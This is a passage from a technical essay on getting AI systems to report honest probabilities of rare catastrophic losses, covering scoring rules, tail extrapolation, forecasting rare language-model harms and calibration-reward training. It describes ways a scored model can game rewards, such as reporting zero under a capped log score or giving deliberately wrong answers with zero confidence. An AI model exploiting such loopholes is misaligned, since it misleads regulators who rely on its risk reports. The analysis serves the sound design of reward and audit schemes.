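Suppose the system in the running example comes to believe that there is a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 10,000, and takes that probability from the case of no loss. Its worst case jumps from 100 to 10,000. If it keeps submitting its old distribution, the reported probability that the loss stays at or below x is too high by 0.000001 for every x between 0 and 10,000. The CRPS adds up the squares of these errors, so the omission raises the expected score by

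10,000 × 0.000001² = 0.00000001.

When losses are measured in billions of dollars, so is the CRPS. Omitting the extreme loss costs the system $10, on top of an expected penalty of about $154 million. Reporting the extreme loss without believing in it would also cost $10.

Unlike the worst case, the mean and expected shortfall change in proportion to the probability of the new possibility. The mean rises from 0.155 to 0.165 and expected shortfall from 14.5 to 15.5, while the 99% quantile stays at 1. If the chance were one in a billion, the mean would rise by only 0.00001 and expected shortfall by 0.001, but the worst case would still be 10,000.

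Brehmer and Strokorb prove that this weakness extends beyond the CRPS. Suppose a system believes G, and F is a distribution with a higher worst case or a heavier tail. If the system reports a mixture that gives F a weight of λ, its expected penalty rises by at most λ/(1 − λ) times the extra penalty that a believer in F would expect from reporting G instead of F, which is a fixed amount. This limit holds because a system that believed the mixture would have to do at least as well by reporting it as by reporting G. Any extra penalty from reporting the mixture when G is right must therefore be offset by a smaller penalty when F is right, and F has a weight of only λ. As λ shrinks, the expected extra penalty for the false report goes to zero, while the reported worst case stays as high as that of F.

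The log score does not reliably elicit the worst case, even though its penalty for ruling out a possible loss can be infinite. A system that believes a loss of 10,000 is possible would never give it a probability of zero. But a system that considers such a loss impossible can give it a one-in-a-million chance while raising its expected penalty by only about 0.000001. A slightly cautious system would therefore give some probability to every loss that the reporting format allows, so the worst case computed from its report would depend more on the format than on the risk.

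Putting all the weight on large losses doesn't help either. If the CRPS counts only thresholds above 100, the earlier omission still costs about $9.90. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, considered using many proper scores at once, in the hope that a false tail would stand out under at least one of them. They found that if the collection penalizes every heavier-tailed report by at least some fixed amount when the truth is G, then the penalty for reporting G when the truth has a heavier tail has no upper limit across the collection. They see no gain in such a collection, because scoring is meant to rank imperfect forecasts and this one would only sort them into right and wrong.

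These results are consistent with strict propriety. The honest distribution is still the only exact optimum, and a system that optimized perfectly would include the one-in-a-million loss to save an expected $10. But training only gets a system close to the optimum. Frongillo and Kash point out that if the formula that turns reports into a statistic isn't continuous, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the lowest expected score without getting close to the right value of the statistic. The formula for the worst case isn't continuous, so a system can be within $10 of the lowest expected score and still be wrong about the worst case by a factor of 100.

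In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned TabPFN and TabICL, two models that make forecasts from tables of data, with several scores. The choice of score changed how well the models performed, even though all strictly proper scores share the same optimum. Using a score that emphasizes the tail doesn't guarantee good tail forecasts. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that a model can improve its score with less reliable probabilities if its forecasts distinguish better between cases, and suggests adding a separate penalty for errors in the tail.

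### Assuming a ceiling

People usually estimate a tail index as a step towards something else, such as a high quantile or expected shortfall, so Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that a regulator could ask for those directly.

Some harms also have a known maximum. No catastrophe can kill more people than are alive, which is about 8 billion. Anyone who gives human extinction a nonzero probability has the same worst case, so asking for it is pointless. The regulator can instead ask for the probability that at least 90% of people die. This is a threshold probability, and the Brier score gives the system a reason to report it honestly, provided that someone can observe the outcome and deliver the reward. The incentive extracts only the probability of coming near the worst case, which is itself assumed.

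A ceiling also limits how much a small error can matter. Misplacing a probability of one in a million can change the expected number of deaths by at most 8,000. Financial losses have no such natural limit. The regulator could create one by counting every loss above $100 trillion as $100 trillion, but the regulator would then be choosing the worst case itself.

### Assuming a shape for the tail

The regulator could also elicit probabilities for moderately large losses and extend them with a formula, but the result depends heavily on the formula. In the running example, the honest probabilities are 0.005 for a loss of at least 10 and 0.001 for a loss of at least 100. If the tail follows a power law, the probability falls by a factor of five for every tenfold increase in the loss, and a loss of at least 10,000 has a probability of 0.00004. This tail is so heavy that the mean loss would be infinite.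 If the tail is exponential instead, the probability falls by a factor of five for every additional 90, and a loss of at least 10,000 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰. The system actually believes that such a loss can't happen. Both formulas fit the two honest reports exactly, so no reward for those reports can help the regulator choose between them.

Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. It doesn't determine which shape applies to a particular risk or how far out the approximation becomes good.

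Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how often language models would do harmful things, such as give instructions for making dangerous chemicals. A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then deploy it to answer billions. Each query has some probability of producing the harmful behavior, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability ("elicitation" here means getting a model to do something, not rewarding an honest report). They measured this probability for 100 to 1,000 queries and converted each probability p to −log(−log p). They assumed that the converted values have a Gumbel tail (an extreme value index of zero), so the logarithm of the share of queries above a given level falls along a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest values and extended it to larger numbers of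 queries.

One comparison used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. For harmful instructions, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Another comparison predicted how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a level that was rarely or never reached in the test set. With 1,000 test queries, the Gumbel method, which extends the top ten measurements, was typically wrong by a factor of about 6. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the measurements was typically wrong by a factor of about 11,000. Both methods started from the same data, so the gap comes entirely from how they extrapolated. The log-normal method also underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

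These are good results for a hard problem, but the predicted quantity is less extreme than a worst case. The highest value among 90,000 queries is roughly a very high quantile, and quantiles are elicitable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts a similar quantity, the probability that the riskiest of n queries will exceed a threshold. If the queries are independent and each exceeds the threshold with probability q, this probability is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so for a given n it is another way of expressing q. If q is one in a million and n is a million, it is about 63%.

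In their experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and the later queries came from the same source as the test queries. They acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk of extrapolating, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops, and measurements taken above it wouldn't reveal this.

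### Scoring the largest of many losses

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, found a way to score claims about the tail index itself. The method needs many losses from the same distribution. The regulator keeps the k largest, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, and applies a proper scoring rule to the ratios. If the tail follows a power law, the ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution that depends only on the tail index, so each forecaster's claimed tail index implies a forecast for the ratios.

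Suppose k is 3 and the four largest losses are 60, 30, 20 and 10. Dividing the first three by the fourth gives ratios of 6, 3 and 2. Under the log score, a claimed index of γ has an average penalty of ln γ + (1/γ + 1) × L, where L is the average logarithm of the ratios. The penalty is lowest when γ equals L, which is about 1.19 here. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger note that this is the Hill estimator, a standard way to estimate the tail index from data.

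The method avoids the impossibility result because its threshold moves outward as more losses come in. Its score then depends on an ever more extreme part of the tail, whereas a weighted score with a fixed threshold always depends on the same part. But the regulator has to assume that the available losses already reach far enough to reveal the true index. In the earlier mixture, where a tail of 1/x had a weight of one in a million, the heavier tail dominated only beyond x = 1,000,000. A loss that large has a probability of about two in a trillion, so the regulator would need more than a trillion losses before the largest ones revealed the true index. With fewer, the score would favor a forecaster who claimed the lighter tail.

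It also matters whether the losses come from one distribution. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger used their method to rank five Pareto forecasts for injury claims in US car insurance. The ranking stayed the same when they split the claims by one characteristic of the policyholders, but changed when they split them by another. An insurer with thousands of claims can investigate such differences, but a regulator has no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

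Allen and colleagues check tail forecasts instead of scoring them. They compare how often losses exceed a high threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would, then compare the sizes of the excesses with the forecast sizes. Both comparisons are necessary. For example, a forecaster that reports every tail probability at a tenth of its true value gets the sizes of the excesses right but their frequency wrong. A forecaster can also pass both comparisons and still be wrong every time. In one of their examples, the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to report tail probabilities that are 50% too high or 50% too low. The errors cancel out on average, so it passes when the check pools all the forecasts.

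## How weak incentives become for rare events

In the running example, the system assigns a probability of 0.001 to a loss of $100 billion. That probability is elicitable, but for events this rare, an honest report earns only slightly more on average than a false one, and random variation easily obscures the difference.

### What a false report costs

Suppose the system reports 0.0001, a tenth of what it believes. Under the Brier score, this raises its expected penalty by the square of the error, 0.0009² = 0.00000081. Under the log score, the increase is

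0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014.

The two scores use different units, so these figures don't show that the log score gives a stronger incentive. But the Brier figure shrinks faster as the event becomes rarer. If the true probability were one in a million and the system again reported a tenth of it, the Brier figure would fall by a factor of a million and the log figure by a factor of a thousand.

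If the regulator raises the stakes to $1 billion per point of Brier score, the false report costs the system $810 on average. That is enough to make a risk-neutral system honest if it can calculate its expected reward exactly. But the actual reward depends mostly on luck. In 999 years out of 1,000 there is no disaster, and the false report earns $990 more than the honest one. In the remaining year it earns about $1.8 million less. The standard deviation of the difference is about $57,000, or 70 times its average. Doubling the payment doubles both the average and the standard deviation, so the false report is as hard to detect as before.

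The regulator needs many questions to average out the luck. Suppose each concerns an independent event with a probability of 0.001, and one forecaster always reports 0.001 while another always reports 0.0001. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that the gap between two such forecasters' average scores depends only on the share of events that happen. The lower forecast wins under the Brier score if that share is below 0.00055, halfway between the two reports, and under the log score if it is below about 0.00039.

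After n questions, the observed share varies around the true 0.1% with a standard error of √(0.001 × 0.999/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the regulator can tell the forecasts apart once the observed share is 1.96 standard errors above the break-even share. If the observed share equals the true one, this takes about 19,000 questions under the Brier score and 10,000 under the log score. Both figures rely on a normal approximation. With that many questions, the regulator has only an even chance of success, because the observed share will be below the true one about half the time. An 80% chance requires about twice as many questions.

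Serafini and colleagues warn that the normal approximation is unreliable for probabilities near zero and use an exact method instead. They compared a correct forecast of 0.001 with one a third as large over 10,000 cases. The correct forecast scored significantly better only 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% under the log score. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive.

The regulator needs enough questions to expect a certain number of disasters, which is 19 in the 19,000-question case and 10 in the 10,000-question case. These counts stay the same for rarer events, so telling a one-in-a-million forecast from one ten times lower would take about 19 million questions in the first case and 10 million in the second.

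A regulator that only wants to test the report of 0.0001, not compare it with another forecast, needs fewer questions. Two or more disasters in 3,500 questions would reject 0.0001 at the 5% level, and that many would occur 86% of the time if the true probability were 0.001. Each question would still have to be an independent chance of a $100 billion loss.

### Scores that respond to ratios

The Brier score depends on the difference between the reported and true probabilities, not their ratio. Serafini and colleagues point out that it therefore ranks a report of zero above any report more than twice the true probability. If the true probability is 0.001, a report of zero scores better than a report of 0.0021. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from a similar example that we can't trust the score to decide which of two forecasts is better.

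If the true probability of a harm is 0.1%, a regulator that believes a report of zero will wrongly skip precautions that cost less than 0.1% of the harm. A regulator that believes a report of 0.21% will wrongly buy precautions that cost between 0.1% and 0.21% of it. If precautions are equally common at all these prices, wrongly buying them is slightly worse overall. But a regulator whose precautions are mostly very cheap needs a score that puts more weight on wrongly skipping them.

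*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses such a score, the Itakura–Saito loss, to judge estimates of how often a model will produce a particular word or word fragment. If the true probability is p and the report is r, the loss is

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of p to r. A regulator that sees only whether the event happened can charge ln r + y/r instead, where y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The expected value of this charge differs from the loss only by an amount that the report can't change.

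The table compares the three scores when the true probability is 0.001.

| Score | Extra penalty for reporting 0.0001 | Extra penalty for reporting 0.01 | Questions needed to tell 0.0001 from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.00000081 | 0.000081 | 19,000 |
| Log | 0.0014 | 0.0067 | 10,000 |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | 7,000 |

The log score penalizes a tenfold overestimate almost five times as much as a tenfold underestimate, despite its reputation for punishing reports that are too low. The Itakura–Saito loss does the reverse. Its break-even share is lower, at about 0.026%, so it needs fewer questions but is slower to expose forecasts that are too high.

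Neyman recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. This score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. But nobody can enforce an infinite penalty, and a single one would make the average score infinitely bad, no matter how many other questions it covered.

*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that capping the penalty, an obvious fix, can make the score improper. Suppose that if a forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability below 0.001, the score uses 0.001 instead. A report of zero then gets the same penalty as a report of 0.001 if the event happens, and a smaller penalty if it doesn't. A system that believes the probability is 0.002 expects a penalty of 0.0138 if it reports zero and 0.0144 if it is honest. Zero is the best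 report for any belief below about 0.0027. The regulator can avoid this by applying the floor to the report itself, so that zero counts as 0.001 whether or not the event happens. An honest report then never has a higher expected penalty than a dishonest one, although the score can't distinguish between probabilities below the floor.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, keep the penalty finite in another way. To score a report, they consider every probability t between the report and the truth, and add up the distance from t to the truth multiplied by

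1/(t + ε)^α.

A higher α puts more weight on the smallest probabilities, and ε stops that weight from becoming infinite at zero. When ε is zero, setting α to 0 gives squared error (up to a factor of 2) and setting it to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. When α is about 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor get the same penalty. With α at 2, ε at 0.00001 and a true probability of 0.001, the penalty is about 95 for reporting zero and about 6 for reporting 0.0001.

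In experiments on small language models, Parulekar and Liu compared two ways of estimating rare probabilities. Their own method often did better when overestimates and underestimates carried roughly equal penalties. The other method tended to overestimate and could do better when the penalty for underestimates was much larger.

### Judging forecasters only by disasters

Since disasters carry most of the information, a regulator might score only the cases in which one happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards forecasters who always predict disaster.

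In the simulation, each outcome has a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and gives the same forecast every time. The "extremist" takes the perfect forecast and shifts it upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. The table shows each forecaster's average CRPS, first over all cases and then over the largest 5% of outcomes. The last column shows a weighted version of the CRPS, also averaged over all cases.

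| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but ranks first on the extreme cases. When outcomes are highly predictable, the perfect forecaster ranks first even on those cases, so the problem is most serious for events that nobody can predict well.

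Lerch and colleagues mention the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter, after a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Serafini and colleagues cite an estimate from the days before the earthquake, which put the probability of one above magnitude 5.5 in the area at around 0.001. That estimate may well have been right, and a single earthquake isn't enough to show it was wrong.

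Forecasters can exploit subtler selection rules too. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall forecasting systems, A and B, by their squared error in hours of heavy rain. If the agency counts only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, B should always forecast the average it would expect if at least 20 mm fell, however unlikely that is. If the agency counts hours in which either system forecast at least 20 mm, B can raise a lower forecast to 20 mm whenever it expects that to beat A's forecast. If only A's forecasts decide which hours count, B can't influence the selection, but A can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

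### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The regulator could keep every case but multiply the penalty by a weight that is larger for disasters. If the system gives outcome y a probability of g(y) and reports a distribution f, its expected penalty is the sum over all outcomes of

w(y) × g(y) × S(f, y).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the penalty a forecaster would expect if its beliefs were proportional to w(y) × g(y). If S is strictly proper, the best report is this reweighted distribution, not g. Suppose the regulator multiplies the penalty by 10 whenever the loss reaches $10 billion. The system in the running example believes a loss that large has a probability of 0.005, but its best report is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.995), or about 0.048. If smaller losses get no weight, its best report gives a loss of at least $10 billion a probability of 1.

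The same reweighting helped to elicit the average loss beyond a threshold, but it misleads a regulator that takes the report at face value. A regulator that knows the weight can convert the reported 0.048 back into 0.005, as long as no outcome has a weight of zero.

The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the problem by putting the weight on thresholds:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The score includes every threshold z whatever the loss turns out to be, and w(z) only sets each threshold's weight, so the total stays proper. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighting only the thresholds above the 95th percentile restored the correct ranking (last column of the table).

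Taggart constructs similar scores for single numbers. For the mean, the score that emphasizes losses above a threshold a works like this:

- If the report x and the loss y are both below a, the penalty is zero.
- If both are above a, it is the ordinary squared error.
- If only the loss is above a, it is (y − a)².
- If only the report is above a, it is (x − y)² − (a − y)².

This score is consistent for the mean, but it helps little with rare catastrophes, because their mean loss is usually far below any threshold of interest. In the running example, with a threshold of $10 billion, every report from $0 to $10 billion has the same expected penalty of 8.1. The quantile version suits rare catastrophes better. The regulator replaces any report or loss below the threshold a with a, then applies the pinball loss, which still rewards accuracy for quantiles above a.

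An unweighted average over all thresholds can hide an improvement in the tail. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) compared two forecasts of electricity demand. One forecast's CRPS was only 1.2% better than the other's, but its loss at the 1% quantile was 14% better.

But weights don't add evidence. In the running example, the CRPS for thresholds between 10 and 100 is 90 times the Brier score for a loss of 100, so it still takes about 19,000 questions to tell a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0001. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at detecting a wrong forecast than tests based on unweighted ones. They attribute this partly to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test is more powerful than one based on the ratio of the probabilities they gave the data, and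 the logarithm of that ratio is the difference in their total log scores. The case for weights is stronger when both forecasts are flawed and the regulator cares more about some flaws than others.

### When more capable models score worse

The choice of score can reverse a ranking of language models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 28 models on forecasts about Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations grow, fight and sometimes collapse. Each model read a report on a game after 60 turns, then forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury or number of cities at seven dates, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. The researchers computed a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) from the five quantiles each model gave (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%). They compared the results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

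At the shortest horizon, more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and performance. At the longest horizon, they tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.42 (the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.72 to −0.02, so this result alone isn't conclusive). But on yes-or-no questions about the same games, scored with a Brier score at a single threshold, the correlation was +0.45. The question format doesn't explain the difference, because Brier scores computed from the same five quantiles gave a correlation of +0.50 for the quantities that often decline.

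Merrill and colleagues suspected that the reversal happens when something grows faster and faster and then stops. They tested this by simulating 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure cut transmission. The models received 60 days of growth data as unlabeled numbers. More capable models again forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.62. In a control with linear growth and a similar sudden drop, more capable models forecast better, with a correlation of +0.61.

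Another experiment tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. At the longest horizon, post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse on 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but never on the linear series.

The reversal also appeared in real data on COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers had chosen those cases because the trend had broken. Measles provides a fairer test because they used all 1,339 suitable series of weekly cases in US states and territories from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, whether or not the outbreak was severe. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

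Telling the models what the numbers represented restored the advantage of more capable models on COVID-19. It made no difference on hyperinflation, even though models asked directly about those episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases.

The reversal comes mainly from the 90% quantile. More capable models extrapolated growth further, so when growth stopped, their 90% quantile was often much too high. Yet outcomes also exceeded it too often. They should exceed a 90% quantile 10% of the time, but they did so 39% of the time at the longest horizon in the game (for the quantities that often decline) and 79% of the time for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to the right rate but scored worse because some of their overestimates were enormous. The pinball loss at this level is only a tenth of the overestimate, so only very large overestimates could outweigh the better coverage.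 For one Brazilian price series, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, then gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

The measles data also show where the two scores differ. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual case counts. Their extra CRPS penalty must therefore come mainly from case counts above the 90th percentile, a level that few outcomes reached but some forecasts far exceeded. Merrill and colleagues recommend using the CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. For measles, those thresholds would have to be higher than almost every outcome.

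Both scores are proper, so neither ranking is a mistake. A hospital that only needs to know whether cases will exceed its number of beds could reasonably choose a more capable model. A hospital that buys supplies in proportion to the forecast could lose a lot of money from one absurd overestimate. The CRPS counts every extra case equally, so a few extremely high forecasts can determine a model's average. A score based on ratios might show a weaker reversal.

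### How far the evidence reaches into the tail

An outcome above the 90% quantile should happen one time in ten, a hundred times as often as the $100 billion loss in the running example. The measles data had too few outcomes to test a 99.9% quantile, since only one or two of the 1,339 should exceed it. The study therefore doesn't show whether more capable models are better or worse at one-in-a-thousand forecasts. It also covers models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer among the newest. No reply or independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

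Some later work tests specialized forecasting models slightly further into the tails. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) checked 1% and 99% quantiles. For two of the four models, the share of outcomes below the 1% quantile was off by more than ten percentage points on average, while the other two models' errors shrank towards the tails. In *t₀* (2026), the tail error arose because the model produces quantiles only from 10% to 90%. A request for the 99% quantile originally returned the 90% quantile, which covered 89.3% of outcomes. Extrapolating from the outermost quantiles roughly halved the loss.

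*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI weather models predicted record-breaking heat better than conventional models did. It also cautions that forecasts can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for extremes.

Simulations could supply the thousands of cases that rarer events require. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) describe the Freeciv benchmark and suggest running the same starting position many times with different random seeds, then scoring each forecast against how often the event happened. Large shocks are already common enough in the games to reveal errors in the lower tail. At the longest horizons, about half of treasury outcomes fell below a model's 10% quantile. But Freeciv has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, and Lee and colleagues caution that forecasting skill there may not carry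 over to a world with adversaries who adapt.

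## Training and paying language models to report probabilities

A score can give an AI system an incentive in two senses. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The model doesn't have to want the reward, or even know about it. After training, a regulator can promise the model a payment, but this only works if the model wants the payment and chooses its report to get it. The same scores can be used in both cases, but they can fail for different reasons.

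### Adding a score for confidence

Developers usually train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake gets the same reward as an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.1 on average and declining to answer earns 0, so training favors the guess. This reward also does nothing to keep the model's stated confidence accurate, because the model earns the same whether it claims to be 10% or 100% sure.

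Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state an answer and the probability q that it is correct. The reward is the usual 1 or 0 minus the Brier score for q. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward for an answer is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That reward is then p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, if one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, the first earns an expected 0.36 with honest confidence and the second earns 0.09. Claiming certainty in the first answer would earn an expected 0.20.

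Both parts of the reward, the bonus for a correct answer and the Brier score, are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, while an honest 60% answer has an expected penalty of 0.24. Damani and colleagues show that replacing the Brier score with the log score again rewards deliberately wrong answers, because the log penalty has no upper limit. The expected reward for an honest report is then negative whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct, so a deliberately wrong answer, which earns 0, scores higher. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 to 10 limits the problem to cases where that chance is below about 1 in 8,000, but no finite bonus removes it.

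This happens because the model chooses the answer, and so chooses the event that its confidence refers to. If the regulator instead asks for the probability of a loss of at least $10 billion, the question fixes the event, so the log score is still safe.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table shows accuracy and calibration error. To calculate calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The "other tasks" are six datasets that the model wasn't trained on.

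| Reward in training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added score almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Prompting helped much less. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

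A low calibration error doesn't show that a model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, since a model that was right 62% of the time could get an error of zero by always reporting 62%. The trained model gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) for the model trained only for correctness. But on the other tasks, its calibration error was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

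### Training on several answers and on real events

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to lists of answers. The model gives several different answers with a confidence for each. It earns 1 for every correct answer, minus the average squared error of its confidences. Honest confidences score best, as they do when several thresholds are scored together, and the best list contains the most likely answers.

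They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared it with a single-answer RLCR model run three times on each question. On medical cases where several diagnoses could be correct, the three-answer model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.65 for the single-answer model, and wrote less than half as much text. However, its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks it did better on both measures, with an average of 1.38 correct solutions versus 0.89 and a first answer that was right 48% of the time versus 27%.

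A list of the most likely answers is a poor format for catastrophic risk. In the running example, the three most likely losses are 0, $1 billion and $10 billion, so the best list of three leaves out the $100 billion loss. A regulator would have to fix the list of outcomes in advance and include the unlikely ones.

Other researchers train models on real events. The training method *AlphaBet* starts with the open model GLM-4.5-Air and 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. For each event, the model searches an archive of news published before a given date and reports a probability for every possible outcome. The reward is the negative Brier score. All the events happened after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorized the outcomes. The model forecasts each event from several earlier dates, which gives 3,965 training tasks.

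On 230 later events, training reduced the average Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version sums the squared errors for all outcomes, so it can be as high as 2.) Assigning the same probability to every outcome would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the untrained model. On a second benchmark, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. The trained model was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model, on the first benchmark and somewhat worse on the second. It was clearly worse than the crowd's forecasts.

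Most of the gain came from the model getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. When the same model read the articles each had found, it scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles.

*AlphaBet* also shows that a strictly proper score doesn't guarantee that training will favor honest probabilities. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, generates a group of reports for each question and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard version divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can distort the incentive to report honestly because the standard deviation depends on which outcome happened.

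Suppose the honest probability is 10% and the reports in the group vary slightly around it. Their Brier scores vary about nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores therefore gives cases where the event doesn't happen nine times as much relative weight. This changes the effective odds from 1:9 to 1:81, so training pushes the reports toward about 1.2%, and the distortion grows as they fall.

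In experiments, leaving out the division improved both the Brier and log scores but hardly changed how often the top-ranked outcome was right. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the score is proper and how the training algorithm uses it.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute cautions that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024, and that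 its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving professional forecasters and bots the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams had been about 20 points. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held first place and five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus tournament on August 20. De Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best humans.

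So AI forecasters are about as good as the best humans on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists three kinds of question on which their skill is less certain:

- conditional questions, such as what will happen if a government adopts a policy
- causal questions, about what difference the policy itself would make
- questions about AI progress

A question about the damage from deploying an AI system can be all three at once. Alexander says that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems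 in mathematics that year, and it did. Alexander describes errors in the same direction every year, which is stronger evidence than one surprise.

Equal average scores also don't establish skill in the upper tail, where capable models made enormous overestimates in the epidemic tests described earlier.

### Whether the reports are beliefs

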